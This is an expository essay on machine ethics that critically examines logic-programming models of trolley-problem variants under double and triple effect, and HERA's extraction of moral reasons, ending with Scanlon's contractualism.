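Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, represent Loop with four lines. With longer names for the atoms, they are:

```
five_survive if hit.
hit if trolley_on_side_track, man_on_side_track.
trolley_on_side_track if divert.
man_on_side_track.
```

The only abducible is "divert". To apply double effect, the program evaluates the same kind of counterfactual as for the bombing raids, by abduction, intervention and prediction:

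> If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have survived.

The observations are "hit" and "five_survive", and "divert" explains both. The intervention makes "hit" false, so the only rule for "five_survive" fails. The counterfactual is therefore valid, which makes the impact a means to saving the five, so the doctrine of double effect forbids the diversion.

For triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a question about how the man came to be on the track:

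> If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him.

This counterfactual is not valid. They conclude that the trolley would have hit the man without any push, because he was already on the track. Since nobody deliberately put him there, the doctrine of triple effect permits the diversion.

In a variant that they call Loop-Push, the side track is empty and a heavy man stands on a footbridge above it. The agent can divert the trolley and also push the man down. In the program, a rule replaces the last fact, and "push" becomes a second abducible:

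```
man_on_side_track if push.
```

The explanation for "hit" and "five_survive" is now "divert" together with "push". The first counterfactual is valid for the same reason as before. For the second, the observations are "push" and "hit", which the same two assumptions explain. The intervention cancels the push, the side track stays empty, and the trolley hits nobody. So the second counterfactual is valid as well:

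| | Loop | Loop-Push |
|---|---|---|
| Without the impact, the five would not have survived | valid | valid |
| Without a push, the trolley would not have hit the man | not valid | valid |
| Double effect | forbids | forbids |
| Triple effect | permits | forbids |

These are the verdicts that Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted, and in ordinary language the runs support these justifications:

Under triple effect, diverting the trolley is permissible in Loop because it saves the five and the man was on the side track without being pushed there.

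Under triple effect, diverting and pushing is impermissible in Loop-Push, because
    the five survive only because the trolley hits the man, and
    it hits him only because the agent pushed him.
```

### A test about an act that is not in the program

The second counterfactual fails in Loop because the procedure cannot explain "push", a reason that has little to do with Kamm. The procedure must first explain the opposite of each part of the counterfactual, here "push" and "hit". But "push" is neither an abducible nor a fact in the Loop program, and no rule yields it, so the procedure stops before the intervention.

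Pereira and Saptawijaya take the failure to mean that the trolley would still have hit the man. That conclusion is true, because nobody pushed him and the trolley did hit him, but it does not follow from the failure. "If the man had not been singing, the trolley would not have hit him" fails in the same way. The semifactual "even if nobody had pushed him, the trolley would still have hit him" also requires an explanation for the push and so fails too, which means the procedure rejects both a statement and its opposite.

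The test is also easy to evade. If the Loop-Push program omitted the rule about pushing and listed "man_on_side_track" as a fact, triple effect would permit the act. The derivation would contain no false statement, since the man was on the side track by the time the trolley arrived.

Kamm's own example of an extra push exposes a further gap. In her example the agent pushes the trolley, to stop it from jumping over a man who is already on the track. She considers this a clear case of intending to hit him. One more condition represents it:

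```
hit if trolley_on_side_track, man_on_side_track, extra_push.
```

If the program checks whether anyone pushed the man, the answer is still no, and triple effect permits the extra push. The programmer has to know to check for pushing the trolley instead. Checking for every deliberate act would not work, because in Loop, too, the trolley would not have hit the man if the agent had not diverted it. The programmer needs an account of why diverting the trolley is innocent and pushing it is not.

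Kamm's account is that diverting removes the threat from the front. A variant of the program, not taken from the published papers, represents the two threats separately:

```
front_clear if divert.
rear_clear if hit.
five_survive if front_clear, rear_clear.
hit if divert, man_on_side_track.
man_on_side_track.
```

If the agent's goal is "front_clear", the impact is not a means to it, because the front would have been clear even if the trolley had not hit the man. Diverting the trolley therefore has a purpose apart from the harm. Pushing the man or the trolley has no such purpose, because the front would have been clear without the push. This program distinguishes the cases on the same grounds as Kamm.

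But if the programmer enters "five_survive" as the goal, the impact is a means again and the program forbids the diversion. The verdict now depends on the agent's goal, which is the part of Kamm's argument that Liao attacks. He finds it implausible that anyone's goal would be to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, since a trolley from behind would be just as lethal. He concludes that the goal must be to stop it from hitting them at all. Otsuka makes the related point that, apart from the fact that the trolley will hit the man, diverting it does not reduce the threat to the five.

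Kamm replies with a case in which the diverted trolley stops but presses a button that sends a wagon toward the five. The wagon would kill them if it did not hit the man first. The two vehicles are more naturally described as two threats, and Kamm holds that the case is morally the same as Loop. Her critics can accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, because nobody would divert a trolley merely to replace it with an equally deadly wagon.

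### What a program would need to know about the agent

Even the program with two threats describes only tracks, bodies and a goal that someone else has supplied. It leaves out the agent's reasons, which "because of" and "in order that" describe. As with Hank's switch, the program therefore gives the same verdict on someone who diverts the trolley to protect the five and someone who diverts it because she has always wanted the man dead.

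Asking whether the agent would still have acted without the impact would not help, because Kamm rejects this test for intention. Both people would leave the switch alone if the side track were empty, one because the five would die anyway and the other because her victim would not be there. Kamm's other tests would distinguish them, but they require information about what each person would do next. A program would have to record, for example, that the agent would push the trolley if it were about to miss the man, or pull him clear if there were time.

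Liao doubts that even this would be enough. Suppose a guest at a party asks his mortal enemy to pass him some nuts, unaware that they include a kind to which he is deathly allergic. The enemy notices this and passes them. The enemy had not been looking for a way to kill the guest and will not try again if the guest leaves the nuts uneaten, but he still intends to kill him by passing them. A program that inferred intentions from persistence would fail to identify this intention.

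Liao also questions whether the distinction matters morally. Suppose a woman invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but would not invite him unless she expected him to insist on paying. She still seems to be taking advantage of him, even though she does not invite him in order to make him pay. In Loop, the bystander takes advantage of a man who gets nothing in return. If using him to save the five is wrong, it is hard to see why using him to remove an obstacle to saving them would be better.

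*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* defends a distinction like Kamm's on the ground that an act is permissible partly because of how it forms the agent's character. On this view, being moved by a harm could affect a person differently from aiming at it. If that justifies the doctrine, a program that omits the agent's reasons leaves out what the doctrine depends on. Kamm tries to restate her doctrine without referring to states of mind, which would suit a logic program better, but Otsuka finds it unclear how the restated principles would classify the looping cases.

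Otsuka describes a case of Derek Parfit's in which the loop is empty, but the diverted trolley presses a lever that drops someone from a bridge into its path. According to Parfit, Kamm would permit the diversion. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program would permit it too, since nobody pushes anyone. But their reason for permitting the diversion in Loop is that the man is already there and no deliberate act put him there. That reason doesn't apply to Parfit's case, because the diversion itself puts the person in the trolley's path.

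### Diverting the trolley in fog

So far the agent has known where the tracks lead. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, add a foggy day. The agent can see only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. The simplified program is:

```
on_loop(X) if divert(X).
hit(X, Y) if on_loop(X), on_side_track(Y).

five_survive if side_track(straight), on_loop(trolley).
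five_survive if side_track(loop), hit(trolley, Y), heavy_enough(Y).

side_track(straight) if foggy.
side_track(loop) if not foggy.

foggy.
on_side_track(man).
heavy_enough(man).
```

Despite its name, "on_loop" means only that something is running along the side track, whatever the track's shape. The agent diverts the trolley, and the program derives that the trolley hits the man and that the five survive. The program also derives that the track is straight, so the first rule for "five_survive" would still apply if the trolley had not hit him. The death is therefore a side effect, and double effect permits the diversion.

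When the fog lifts, the agent updates the program with "not foggy", and the program derives that the track loops. The same counterfactual is now valid, because the five survive only if the trolley hits someone heavy enough to stop it. Double effect therefore forbids the act that it permitted earlier.

The program mixes facts about the world with the agent's beliefs. Fog does not make a track straight, so "side_track(straight) if foggy" is plausible only as a rule about what the agent believes. Yet "five_survive" is supposed to describe what actually happens to the five. In the fog, the program derives this true conclusion from the false premise that the side track is straight. If the man had been lighter, the program would still have derived "five_survive", even though the five would have died.

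### "Had I known what I know today"

The agent now has to defend an act that looks different in hindsight. Saptawijaya and Pereira suggest that he can do so with a compound counterfactual, which has this form:

> Had I known what I know today, then if I had acted differently, something better would have happened.

The agent tries to show that no alternative would have turned out better, even given what he knows now. If he is right, he has nothing to regret about the result. QUALM can evaluate such statements because, when it temporarily changes the past, it keeps what the agent has learned since, such as the true shape of the track. Psychologists call thoughts about worse alternatives downward counterfactuals, and people often use them to console themselves.

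For the foggy day, the statement becomes "Had I known that the side track loops, then if I had not diverted the trolley, the five would have survived." Saptawijaya and Pereira report that the inner counterfactual is not valid, and they take this to mean that saving the five required the diversion. They infer that the alternative would not have been morally better. They add that the decision was permissible under double effect at the time, although the agent would not have made it if he had known what he learned later.

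The inner counterfactual does fail, but for the wrong reason. Under the formal definition, both parts of a counterfactual must be false in the actual situation. The "if" part here is "I did not divert the trolley", which is false. The "then" part is "the five survived", which is true. The procedure looks for an explanation of these two observations:

```
divert(trolley)
not five_survive
```

There is none, because under the updated program diverting the trolley saves the five. The procedure stops at the first step, as it did when it looked for the missing push in Loop.

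To see that this failure cannot show that the diversion was required, suppose that the trolley had working brakes and would have stopped by itself:

```
five_survive if brakes_work.
brakes_work.
```

The agent has now killed a man needlessly. But the five survived, so the inner counterfactual still has no explanation and is not valid. The agent could use Saptawijaya and Pereira's argument to claim that saving the five required the diversion.

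The definition contains the means to repair this. The agent can ask instead whether the following is valid:

> If I had not diverted the trolley, the five would not have survived.

Both parts of the counterfactual are false in the actual situation, as the procedure requires, and "divert(trolley)" explains the observations. Cancelling the diversion leaves the trolley off the side track, so no rule for "five_survive" applies and the counterfactual is valid. If the brakes worked, it would be invalid. The procedure also gives the right answers for the semifactual "even if I had not diverted the trolley, the five would still have survived", which presupposes that the five did survive.

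The repaired argument shows that the diversion was necessary to save the five, but leaves open whether the alternative would have been better. The fog program has no rule that compares one death with five. The counterfactual "if I had not diverted the trolley, it would not have hit the man" is also valid in the program, and the man's family would cite it as evidence that the alternative would have been better. To decide between the two arguments, the program needs something like ACORDA's preference for fewer deaths.

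Adding that preference would let the agent make his comparison, but it would not satisfy a defender of double effect, who forbids Ian's shove on the footbridge no matter how many people it would save. By the same reasoning, showing that there was no other way to save the five does not answer the objection that the agent used a man as a means.

Saptawijaya and Pereira's second defence, which they connect with Scanlon's contractualism, is that triple effect can serve as an exception to double effect. Once the agent knows that the track loops, the case has the structure of Loop, and triple effect permits the diversion. But triple effect covers people who act because a harm will occur. In the fog, the agent did not know that the man's death would help anyone, so he could not have acted because of it. The exception shows only that someone who had known about the loop could also have diverted the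 trolley.

### The man in the cart

The story continues with a discovery before the trolley arrives. The man on the side track is too light to stop it. There is a heavy cart on a bridge over the loop, and the agent can push it down. Saptawijaya and Pereira add these lines, and withdraw the fact that the man is heavy enough:

```
on_side_track(X) if on_bridge(X), push(X).
on_side_track(Y) if push(X), inside(Y, X).
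on_bridge(cart).
heavy_enough(cart).
```

Anything can be the object of "push", which is an abducible. The program finds that the agent can save the five by diverting the trolley and pushing the cart. But a heavy man is hidden inside the cart, and the agent learns about him only later:

```
inside(heavy_man, cart).
heavy_enough(heavy_man).
```

(The published version of the first fact omits "cart", so the rule would not apply to it.) The program now derives that the hidden man was on the side track and that the trolley hit him. Saptawijaya and Pereira discuss three counterfactuals:

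| Counterfactual | Their result |
|---|---|
| If the trolley had not hit the hidden man, the five would not have survived | valid |
| If the agent had not pushed the hidden man, the trolley would not have hit him | not valid |
| If the agent had not pushed the cart, the trolley would not have hit the hidden man | valid |

They conclude from the first that the man's death was instrumental in saving the five, and from the second that the agent may appeal to triple effect, because pushing the man did not cause the impact. The third supports this by identifying pushing the cart as the cause.

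The first result does not follow from the printed rules. If the trolley had not hit the hidden man, it would still have hit the cart, and "heavy_enough(cart)" is a fact. The second rule for "five_survive" would still apply and the five would still survive, so the counterfactual is not valid. The man's death is therefore a side effect even under double effect, so the agent does not need the more permissive doctrine. To get the published result, the programmer would have to delete "heavy_enough(cart)", so that only the man's weight could stop the trolley.

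With that fact deleted, the defence depends on the word "push". In the second counterfactual, the procedure supposes for the sake of argument that the agent pushed the man as well as the cart. It then cancels the push on the man, and the cart still carries him onto the track. But most people would say that someone who pushes a cart with a man in it also pushes the man. A programmer who agrees can replace the first two rules with these:

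```
pushed(X) if on_bridge(X), push(X).
pushed(Y) if push(X), inside(Y, X).
on_side_track(X) if pushed(X).
```

The cart, the man, the bridge and the agent's movements are the same as before, but "push" now stands for what the agent pushes directly, and "pushed" for whatever moves as a result. Pushing the cart yields "pushed(heavy_man)". If the intervention makes this false, the man does not land on the track and the trolley does not hit him. The counterfactual is valid, as in Loop-Push, so the doctrine of triple effect forbids the act.

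The third counterfactual shows the difficulty even without new rules. In Loop-Push, the fact that the trolley would not have hit the man without the push counted against the agent. Here Saptawijaya and Pereira use a counterfactual of the same form to defend the agent, and the only change is that the agent pushes a cart.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a killer who defends himself with a similar choice of words. A zoo owner hires him to shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. Accused of murder, he says he intended to kill a mammal and not a human being. Here the problem of closeness affects acts as well as effects. An agent who knew about the man in the cart could say he pushed only a cart, and the program would accept his excuse because its rules do not represent what he knew.

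The agent's ignorance makes the published story sympathetic. He thought he was pushing an ordinary cart, so he acted neither to make the hidden man die nor because the man would die. He is innocent whether he pushed the man or only the cart.

### Justification, excuse and the available evidence

Philosophers and lawyers commonly distinguish a justification from an excuse. Someone who justifies an act argues that it was not wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits, or at least does not dispute, that it was wrong but argues that they deserve less blame or none. For example, "I broke the window to let the child out of the burning house" is a justification, whereas "I thought the house was on fire" may be only an excuse.

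Whether ignorance justifies an act or excuses the agent depends on what makes acts right. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit distinguishes several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the facts were as the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe. The belief-relative sense depends on what the agent actually believes, however careless the belief.

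The fog program gives a different answer for the facts and for the evidence, if the visible part of the track gave the agent good reason to think it straight:

| Doctrine | Given the facts: the track loops | Given the evidence: the track is straight |
|---|---|---|
| Double effect | impermissible | permissible |
| Triple effect | permissible | permissible |

Under double effect, the agent's act was right given his evidence but wrong given the facts. If what he ought to have done depends on his evidence, he has a justification and needs no compound counterfactual. If it depends on the facts, he acted wrongly, and his ignorance can only excuse him. Under triple effect, he needs no excuse on either view.

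The compound counterfactual belongs partly to each approach. "Had I known what I know today" replaces the agent's evidence with the facts, much as Parfit's definition of fact-relative wrongness does. But Parfit's definition is about whether the act would be wrong, while the compound counterfactual is about whether an alternative would have had a better result. Saptawijaya and Pereira admit that their agent would not have diverted the trolley if he had known about the loop. People usually say they would have acted differently when they are making an excuse. Someone who claims that an act was justified given the facts would normally be prepared to do it again.

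A programmer could represent the difference by keeping two sets of facts, one for the situation and one for the agent's evidence, and running the double-effect test on each. A further rule, again not from the published papers, would combine the results:

```
excused(Act) if wrong_on_facts(Act), not wrong_on_evidence(Act),
                not careless(Act).
```

The first two conditions hold for the diversion in fog. The third matters because the agent might have been able to see the curve by walking a few steps. A rule that infers a straight track from fog does not distinguish a careful observer from a careless one. Because of the default negation, the new rule would excuse a careless agent if nobody had recorded the carelessness.

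The cart needs the same treatment. The agent's evidence was that his plan would kill only the lighter man on the side track. In fact it killed two people, because the program still derives that the trolley hits both the lighter man and the man in the cart. Two deaths are fewer than five, so a simple count would favour the plan either way. But if the doctrine forbids using people as means, and only the hidden man's weight stops the trolley, as in one version of the program, then the act was wrong given the facts and permissible given the evidence. The agent could then defend himself better by saying that he did not know anyone was in the cart than by saying that he pushed only the cart.

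Markoč (2016) argues that intentions may show what kind of people we are and whether we deserve praise or blame, but never explain why an act is permissible or forbidden. He therefore rejects both double and triple effect. If he is right, leaving the agent's reasons out of these programs does not affect their verdicts on acts, but the two doctrines they apply are the wrong tests for those verdicts. *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* also separates the moral worth of an agent from the permissibility of an act, yet keeps the doctrine. On either view, it is a mistake to use the same derivation to decide whether an act was wrong and whether the agent is to blame, and the difference matters in cases like that of the man in the fog.

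## A robot that separates sufficient from necessary reasons

*Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) describes a program that computes both which facts were enough to settle a moral verdict and which facts would have to change for the verdict to change. The two answers can differ. A person who asks why an act is forbidden may want either one, but seldom wants to read a whole derivation.

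The program extends HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library that lets a robot judge acts by several ethical principles. HERA already returned "true" if an act was permissible and "false" if not. Lindner and Möllney extract the reasons from the same formula that produces this verdict, so nobody has to write explanations separately.

### One person on each track

In their main example, a trolley will kill person 1 unless a bystander pulls a lever, in which case it will kill person 2. HERA represents the situation as a causal model, which contains

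- the available acts, "pull" and "refrain";
- the possible consequences, "death1" and "death2";
- an equation for each consequence: death1 = not pull, death2 = pull;
- what the agent intends by each act;
- a number for each act and outcome, here −1 for a death, 1 for a survival and 0 for both acts.

A negative number means something is bad. One thing causes another if both are true and the second becomes false when HERA sets the first to false. Pulling therefore causes the death of person 2. Refraining causes nothing, because "refrain" does not appear in any equation.

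Each ethical principle is a logical formula. The deontological principle permits an act if the act is not bad in itself. The do-no-harm principle permits an act if, for every consequence, either the act does not cause it or it is not bad.

HERA computes the value of every consequence in the model and then checks whether the principle's formula is true. It does not chain rules together to reach a verdict, so it is not a logic program. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) describes HERA's core as a model checker.

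### From a formula to its reasons

Suppose that the bystander refrains. Person 1 dies and person 2 survives. Nothing can cause an outcome that does not occur, so the do-no-harm formula comes down to two lines:

```
(not causes(refrain, death1)     or  not bad(death1))     and
(not causes(refrain, survival2)  or  not bad(survival2))
```

Call this formula F, and write "S ⊨ F" for "F is true whenever S is". Lindner and Möllney define three types of reason:

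| Type of reason | Form | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason S | statements joined by "and" | S is true in the situation, S ⊨ F, and no smaller part of S guarantees F |
| Necessary reason N | statements joined by "or" | F ⊨ N, and F guarantees no smaller part of N |
| Necessary part of a sufficient reason | a necessary reason | a single sufficient reason contains every statement in N |

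The third type adapts a definition of causes by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The program finds all three as follows:

1. If the act is permissible, take the principle's formula as F. If it is impermissible, take the formula's negation.
2. List every combination of true and false statements that makes F true, and discard impossible ones, such as those in which an act is both good and bad.
3. Reduce each combination to the smallest parts that still guarantee F. The parts that are true in the situation are the sufficient reasons.
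4. Do the same for the negation of F, without checking what is true in the situation, and negate the results. These are the necessary reasons. Remove from each any statement that is false in the situation.
5. Look for necessary reasons that lie wholly within a sufficient reason.

For refraining, the third step produces four candidates, each with one statement from each line of F:

| Candidate | True in the situation? |
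|---|---|
| Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and it does not cause person 2's survival | yes |
| Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad | yes |
| Person 1's death is not bad, and refraining does not cause person 2's survival | no |
| Person 1's death is not bad, and person 2's survival is not bad | no |

(The published versions of the last two mention person 1's survival, apparently by mistake.) The first two candidates are the sufficient reasons.

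The necessary reasons are the two lines of F. HERA removes "person 1's death is not bad" from the first line, because it is false, and keeps "refraining does not cause person 1's death". Both sufficient reasons contain this statement, but neither contains both statements in the second line. HERA can therefore answer that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death.

### The same verdict for different reasons

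The deontological principle also permits refraining, but for another reason:

| Act | Deontological principle | Do-no-harm principle |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | permissible, because refraining is not bad | permissible, because refraining does not cause person 1's death |
| Pull | permissible, because pulling is not bad | impermissible, because person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it |

Someone who saw only the verdicts on refraining could not tell which principle the robot was using. The robot's reasons reveal the principle and also suggest what its verdict on pulling would be.

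Textbooks often report that deontology forbids pulling the lever. Lindner and Möllney note that a programmer could get this verdict by giving "pull" a negative number. HERA's explanation would then be that pulling is impermissible because it is bad, which merely repeats the programmer's judgement, much as the label "i_kill" did in ACORDA. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the related concern that a human must build HERA's causal models in advance and the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change.

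Some verdicts have no single necessary reason. Suppose that pulling the lever would kill both people. Under the do-no-harm principle there are two sufficient reasons for the verdict that pulling is impermissible:

```
bad(death1) and causes(pull, death1)
bad(death2) and causes(pull, death2)
```

Either death is enough to make pulling impermissible, so neither is necessary. The program finds four necessary reasons, such as "pulling causes death 1 or pulling causes death 2", and each combines a statement about one death with a statement about the other. No sufficient reason contains both, so there are no reasons of the third type here. HERA can concisely explain why the bystander may not kill one person, but not why he may not kill two.

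Most people would say that pulling the lever kills two people, and would think the second death made the act worse. The formula cannot express this, because once one death has made the act impermissible, the second does not change the verdict.

### Using the method on a logic program

The do-no-harm principle is easy to write as a rule:

```
impermissible(Act) if causes(Act, C), bad(C).
```

If a program has no circular rules, a conclusion is true exactly when the body of at least one of its rules is true. A programmer can therefore join the bodies with "or" into one formula and extract reasons from it in the same way. With circular rules, the formula and the program can give different results. When pulling kills two people, the rule applies twice, once for each death. Each application gives a sufficient reason, and a necessary reason takes one condition from each. A proof tree lacks this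 information because it shows one successful derivation and does not show whether another would have led to the same verdict.

HERA's developers also used answer set programming directly. Möllney's bachelor's thesis at Freiburg, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (2019), computed necessary reasons with an answer set program. The program generates sets of statements and keeps those whose negation would make the formula false.

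### Correct reasons that nobody would give

Möllney applied five principles to four dilemmas. In one, terrorists have hijacked a plane with 100 passengers and intend to fly it into a building with 500 people inside. The government can shoot the plane down over a desert, and the passengers die either way.

The principle of double effect permits shooting, and the program returned twelve necessary reasons. One was that the passengers' deaths are not the means of saving the building. Another was that they are not the means of saving the 500 people. The second matters far more, but the program does not rank reasons, so a robot that picked one at random might give the first.

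The principle of double effect forbids refraining, partly because it requires the agent to intend some good consequence, and a government that does nothing intends none. One of the program's nine sufficient reasons for this verdict was that the government does not intend the passengers' deaths, the destruction of the building or the deaths of the people in it. This guarantees that the requirement is not met, because these are the only consequences that occur in the model. But morally, not intending 600 deaths counts in the government's favor, if anything.

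The Pareto principle forbids an act if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It also forbids refraining from shooting, and one necessary reason is that the passengers die. If refraining spared them, shooting would no longer be at least as good in every respect. But the passengers also die if the government shoots, so their deaths do not favour shooting.

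Möllney found that most of these reasons made sense only to someone who knew both the causal model and the principle. To fix this, she had the program treat linked statements, such as "pulling causes this death" and "this death is bad", as one unit that it may not split. This reduced the nine sufficient reasons against refraining to two, and sixteen necessary reasons for shooting under the Pareto principle to one. But the program also began to report that consequences do not cause themselves. The programmer has to mark the units for each principle, and so must decide in advance what belongs together in a reason. Möllney judged the results herself and did not test them on other people.

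The computation is also slow. The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, and Möllney's program took 4 minutes and 39 seconds just to put the double-effect formula for the plane into the required form.

### Reasons for and against whole plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) argue that judging each action separately can go wrong. A utilitarian robot that did this, for example, could never accept a temporary loss needed for a greater benefit later.

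They therefore judge a utilitarian plan by its final state. Their do-no-harm principle permits a plan only if every harm in the final state would still be there no matter which action or actions the robot skipped. This rules out a plan to put two lethal doses of poison in a drink, because skipping both doses would save the victim, even though skipping only one would not.

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) extract reasons for verdicts on plans. If a plan contains two bad actions, either is a sufficient reason for a deontologist to forbid it. To find a necessary reason, their system looks for a smallest set of facts that includes at least one from each sufficient reason. Here that set includes the badness of both actions, so the system reports that the plan is impermissible because both are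 bad. From this the user can see that both actions must be avoided, and the explanation is closer to what people say about a lever that kills two.

The system also answers questions like "why this rather than that?" In the ordinary trolley case, a railway conductor asks why the robot advises him to leave the lever alone rather than pull it. The system looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the do-no-harm principle. Finding none, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes pulling, and identifies why that plan is impermissible. The conductor learns that pulling the lever would cause one death, whereas refraining does not cause the five deaths. He can ask again under utilitarianism, which permits pulling because saving five lives is better than saving one.

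### What people learned from the explanations

Krarup and colleagues tested such explanations online. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever in the ordinary trolley case, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. In three of the six groups, the explanation also covered not pulling the lever. Participants then had to predict the same robot's verdict on pushing a man off a footbridge, regardless of their own opinion.

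Those who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than those who had read either of the other explanations (p < .0001). The comparison with the deontological explanation is the most informative, because both groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible. The utilitarian group had read that this was because saving five lives is better than saving one, and the deontological group that it was because pulling a lever is not inherently bad. The difference in their answers must therefore have come from the reasons they were given.

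Describing the alternative as well did not help significantly. The two most notable differences narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .07 and p = .065). Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the comparison for themselves.

Every group in the experiment received an explanation, and the experiment did not compare sufficient with necessary reasons, so it does not show which type people find more useful. The deontological explanation mentioned only levers, so participants had to decide for themselves that pushing a man is inherently bad, and they probably consulted their own moral views to do so. A perfect prediction would show that participants understood the robot's principle, but they might still not consider its verdict justified.

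The way a robot presents its decision may also affect how people judge the robot. *Felix Lindner Publications* summarises a pilot study in which Lindner and Hanna Stellmach showed 80 people a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. The results suggest that participants unfamiliar with the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same act if it expressed uncertainty.

### Visiting a friend in hospital

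HERA's reasons explain why a formula is true, but they do not always count in favour of an act. Väyrynen likewise distinguishes normative reasons from explanatory reasons, which explain features of acts, including their moral features. The do-no-harm principle allows refraining because refraining does not cause person 1's death. A bystander defending this choice would more naturally say that it lets person 2 live. The causal model records this survival as good, but the do-no-harm formula refers only to what is bad and what the act causes, so the program can never return as a reason that the survival is good.

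Lindner and Möllney acknowledge the problem with an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker's 1976 article on what he called the schizophrenia of modern ethical theories. A patient is delighted by a visitor until he learns that the man came out of duty rather than friendship. Stocker objects that people who acted on the reasons such theories supply would miss much of what is valuable in friendship and love. HERA's reasons would be even more disappointing. "I am visiting you because visiting is not bad" and "I am visiting you because it does no harm" are correct but absurd things to say to a patient. Lindner and Möllney think the visitor should mention care for the patient.

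One can reply that HERA explains why an action is permitted, whereas the patient wants to know why his friend came. "It does no harm" is a reasonable answer to a nurse who asks whether the visit is allowed. A programmer could also choose a principle that requires good intentions and enter the patient's comfort as an intended good, which HERA could then cite as a reason. This is a better reason, though Stocker would object to a visitor who saw the patient only as an opportunity to produce some good.

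Other researchers start from the reasons instead of extracting them from a principle. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) builds on normative reasons without committing the system to one ethical theory. Dargasz's agent likewise derives its obligations from defaults. A robot built this way could give "a friend is in hospital" as its reason for visiting. But someone would have to supply that default or teach it to the robot, whereas HERA needs only a causal model and a principle. The patient might also still wonder whether a robot acting on a default is visiting out of friendship.

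## A jury, a rescue story and a dose of insulin: giving reasons to other people

A patient who asks why his friend came to see him wants a reason addressed to him. Scanlon's contractualism puts asking for and giving such reasons at the centre of morality. It holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Saptawijaya and Pereira read two of their programs, one about a jury and one about a robot that rescues a princess, as examples of Scanlon's approach. Other researchers have represented moral disputes directly, as arguments that attack one another.

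### What no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. In his view, morality depends on which reasons people have for rejecting a principle, and whether those reasons are good enough given everyone else's. Nobody has to agree, even hypothetically.

Suppose a principle requires passers-by to pull drowning children out of ponds. A passer-by can object that the rescue will ruin his clothes. But without the principle the child drowns, and a reasonable passer-by withdraws his objection when he compares it with the child's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that this comparison considers each person's objection separately, so a thousand people with ruined clothes cannot combine their objections to outweigh one child's.

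Objections need not concern well-being. A principle that distributes some burden by race may leave a person no worse off than one that distributes it by lot, but he can still reject it because it fails to respect him. The word "reasonably" also implies that the people who object are themselves looking for principles that others could not reasonably reject, which is how Scanlon describes them in a passage quoted in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (Everson, 2007).

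Scanlon calls this form of justification interactive and contrasts it with Gerald Gaus's theory. Gaus holds that every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a principle to having no principle. A single citizen who thinks the poor deserve no help could then block a duty to help them. Scanlon replies that allowing this shows no respect for the people whose need the citizen dismisses.

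### Whether an act is permissible, and how the agent decided

Five patients will die without a drug, and a sixth will die unless he gets the hospital's whole supply. The doctors may treat the five and let the sixth die. Now suppose the five need organs instead, and the doctors could get them by withholding the drug from the sixth patient. Nearly everyone thinks they must not do this. According to the doctrine of double effect, this is because the doctors in the second case would intend his death.

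Scanlon offers a different explanation in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. The duty to treat a patient has an exception when more people need the same drug, but none when other people would benefit from the patient's death. A programmer could write this as follows:

```
must_treat(P) if needs_drug(P), not exception(P).
exception(P) if drug_would_save_more(P).
```

In the organ case, the drug itself would save nobody else, so the program cannot derive "exception" and the doctors must treat the sixth patient. None of the program's conditions refers to the doctors' intentions. Scanlon leaves out a second exception because it would treat people's bodies as resources on which everyone has an equal claim, which he thinks anyone could reasonably reject.

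Intentions matter when we appraise how someone decided to act, which is a different question from whether the act was wrong. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. His friend may criticise him for thinking that profit was a good enough reason, but the act was wrong because he had promised, and would have been wrong whatever his reason. In the paper, Scanlon distinguishes using a principle prospectively, to decide what to do, from using it retrospectively, to appraise how someone decided. He later called these uses deliberative and critical, according to Metapsychology's review of *Moral Dimensions*.

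Scanlon thinks that double effect is appealing because people confuse these two uses. He imagines a commander who describes a planned air raid to the prime minister and asks whether it is permissible. Scanlon thinks it would be absurd for her to answer that it depends on what the commander intends. Defenders of the doctrine reply that the answer can sound odd for other reasons. Scanlon does allow intentions an indirect role. If a politician tells a friend about her campaign plans, and the friend secretly intends to run for the same post, he wrongs her by letting her continue, because she is confiding in him on an assumption that his intention makes false.

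In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira understand deliberative use as a search for the principles that apply to an act and the considerations that justify exceptions to them. They describe morality, seen this way, as "(possibly defeasible) argumentative consensus". This view interests logic programmers because default negation handles principles with exceptions well.

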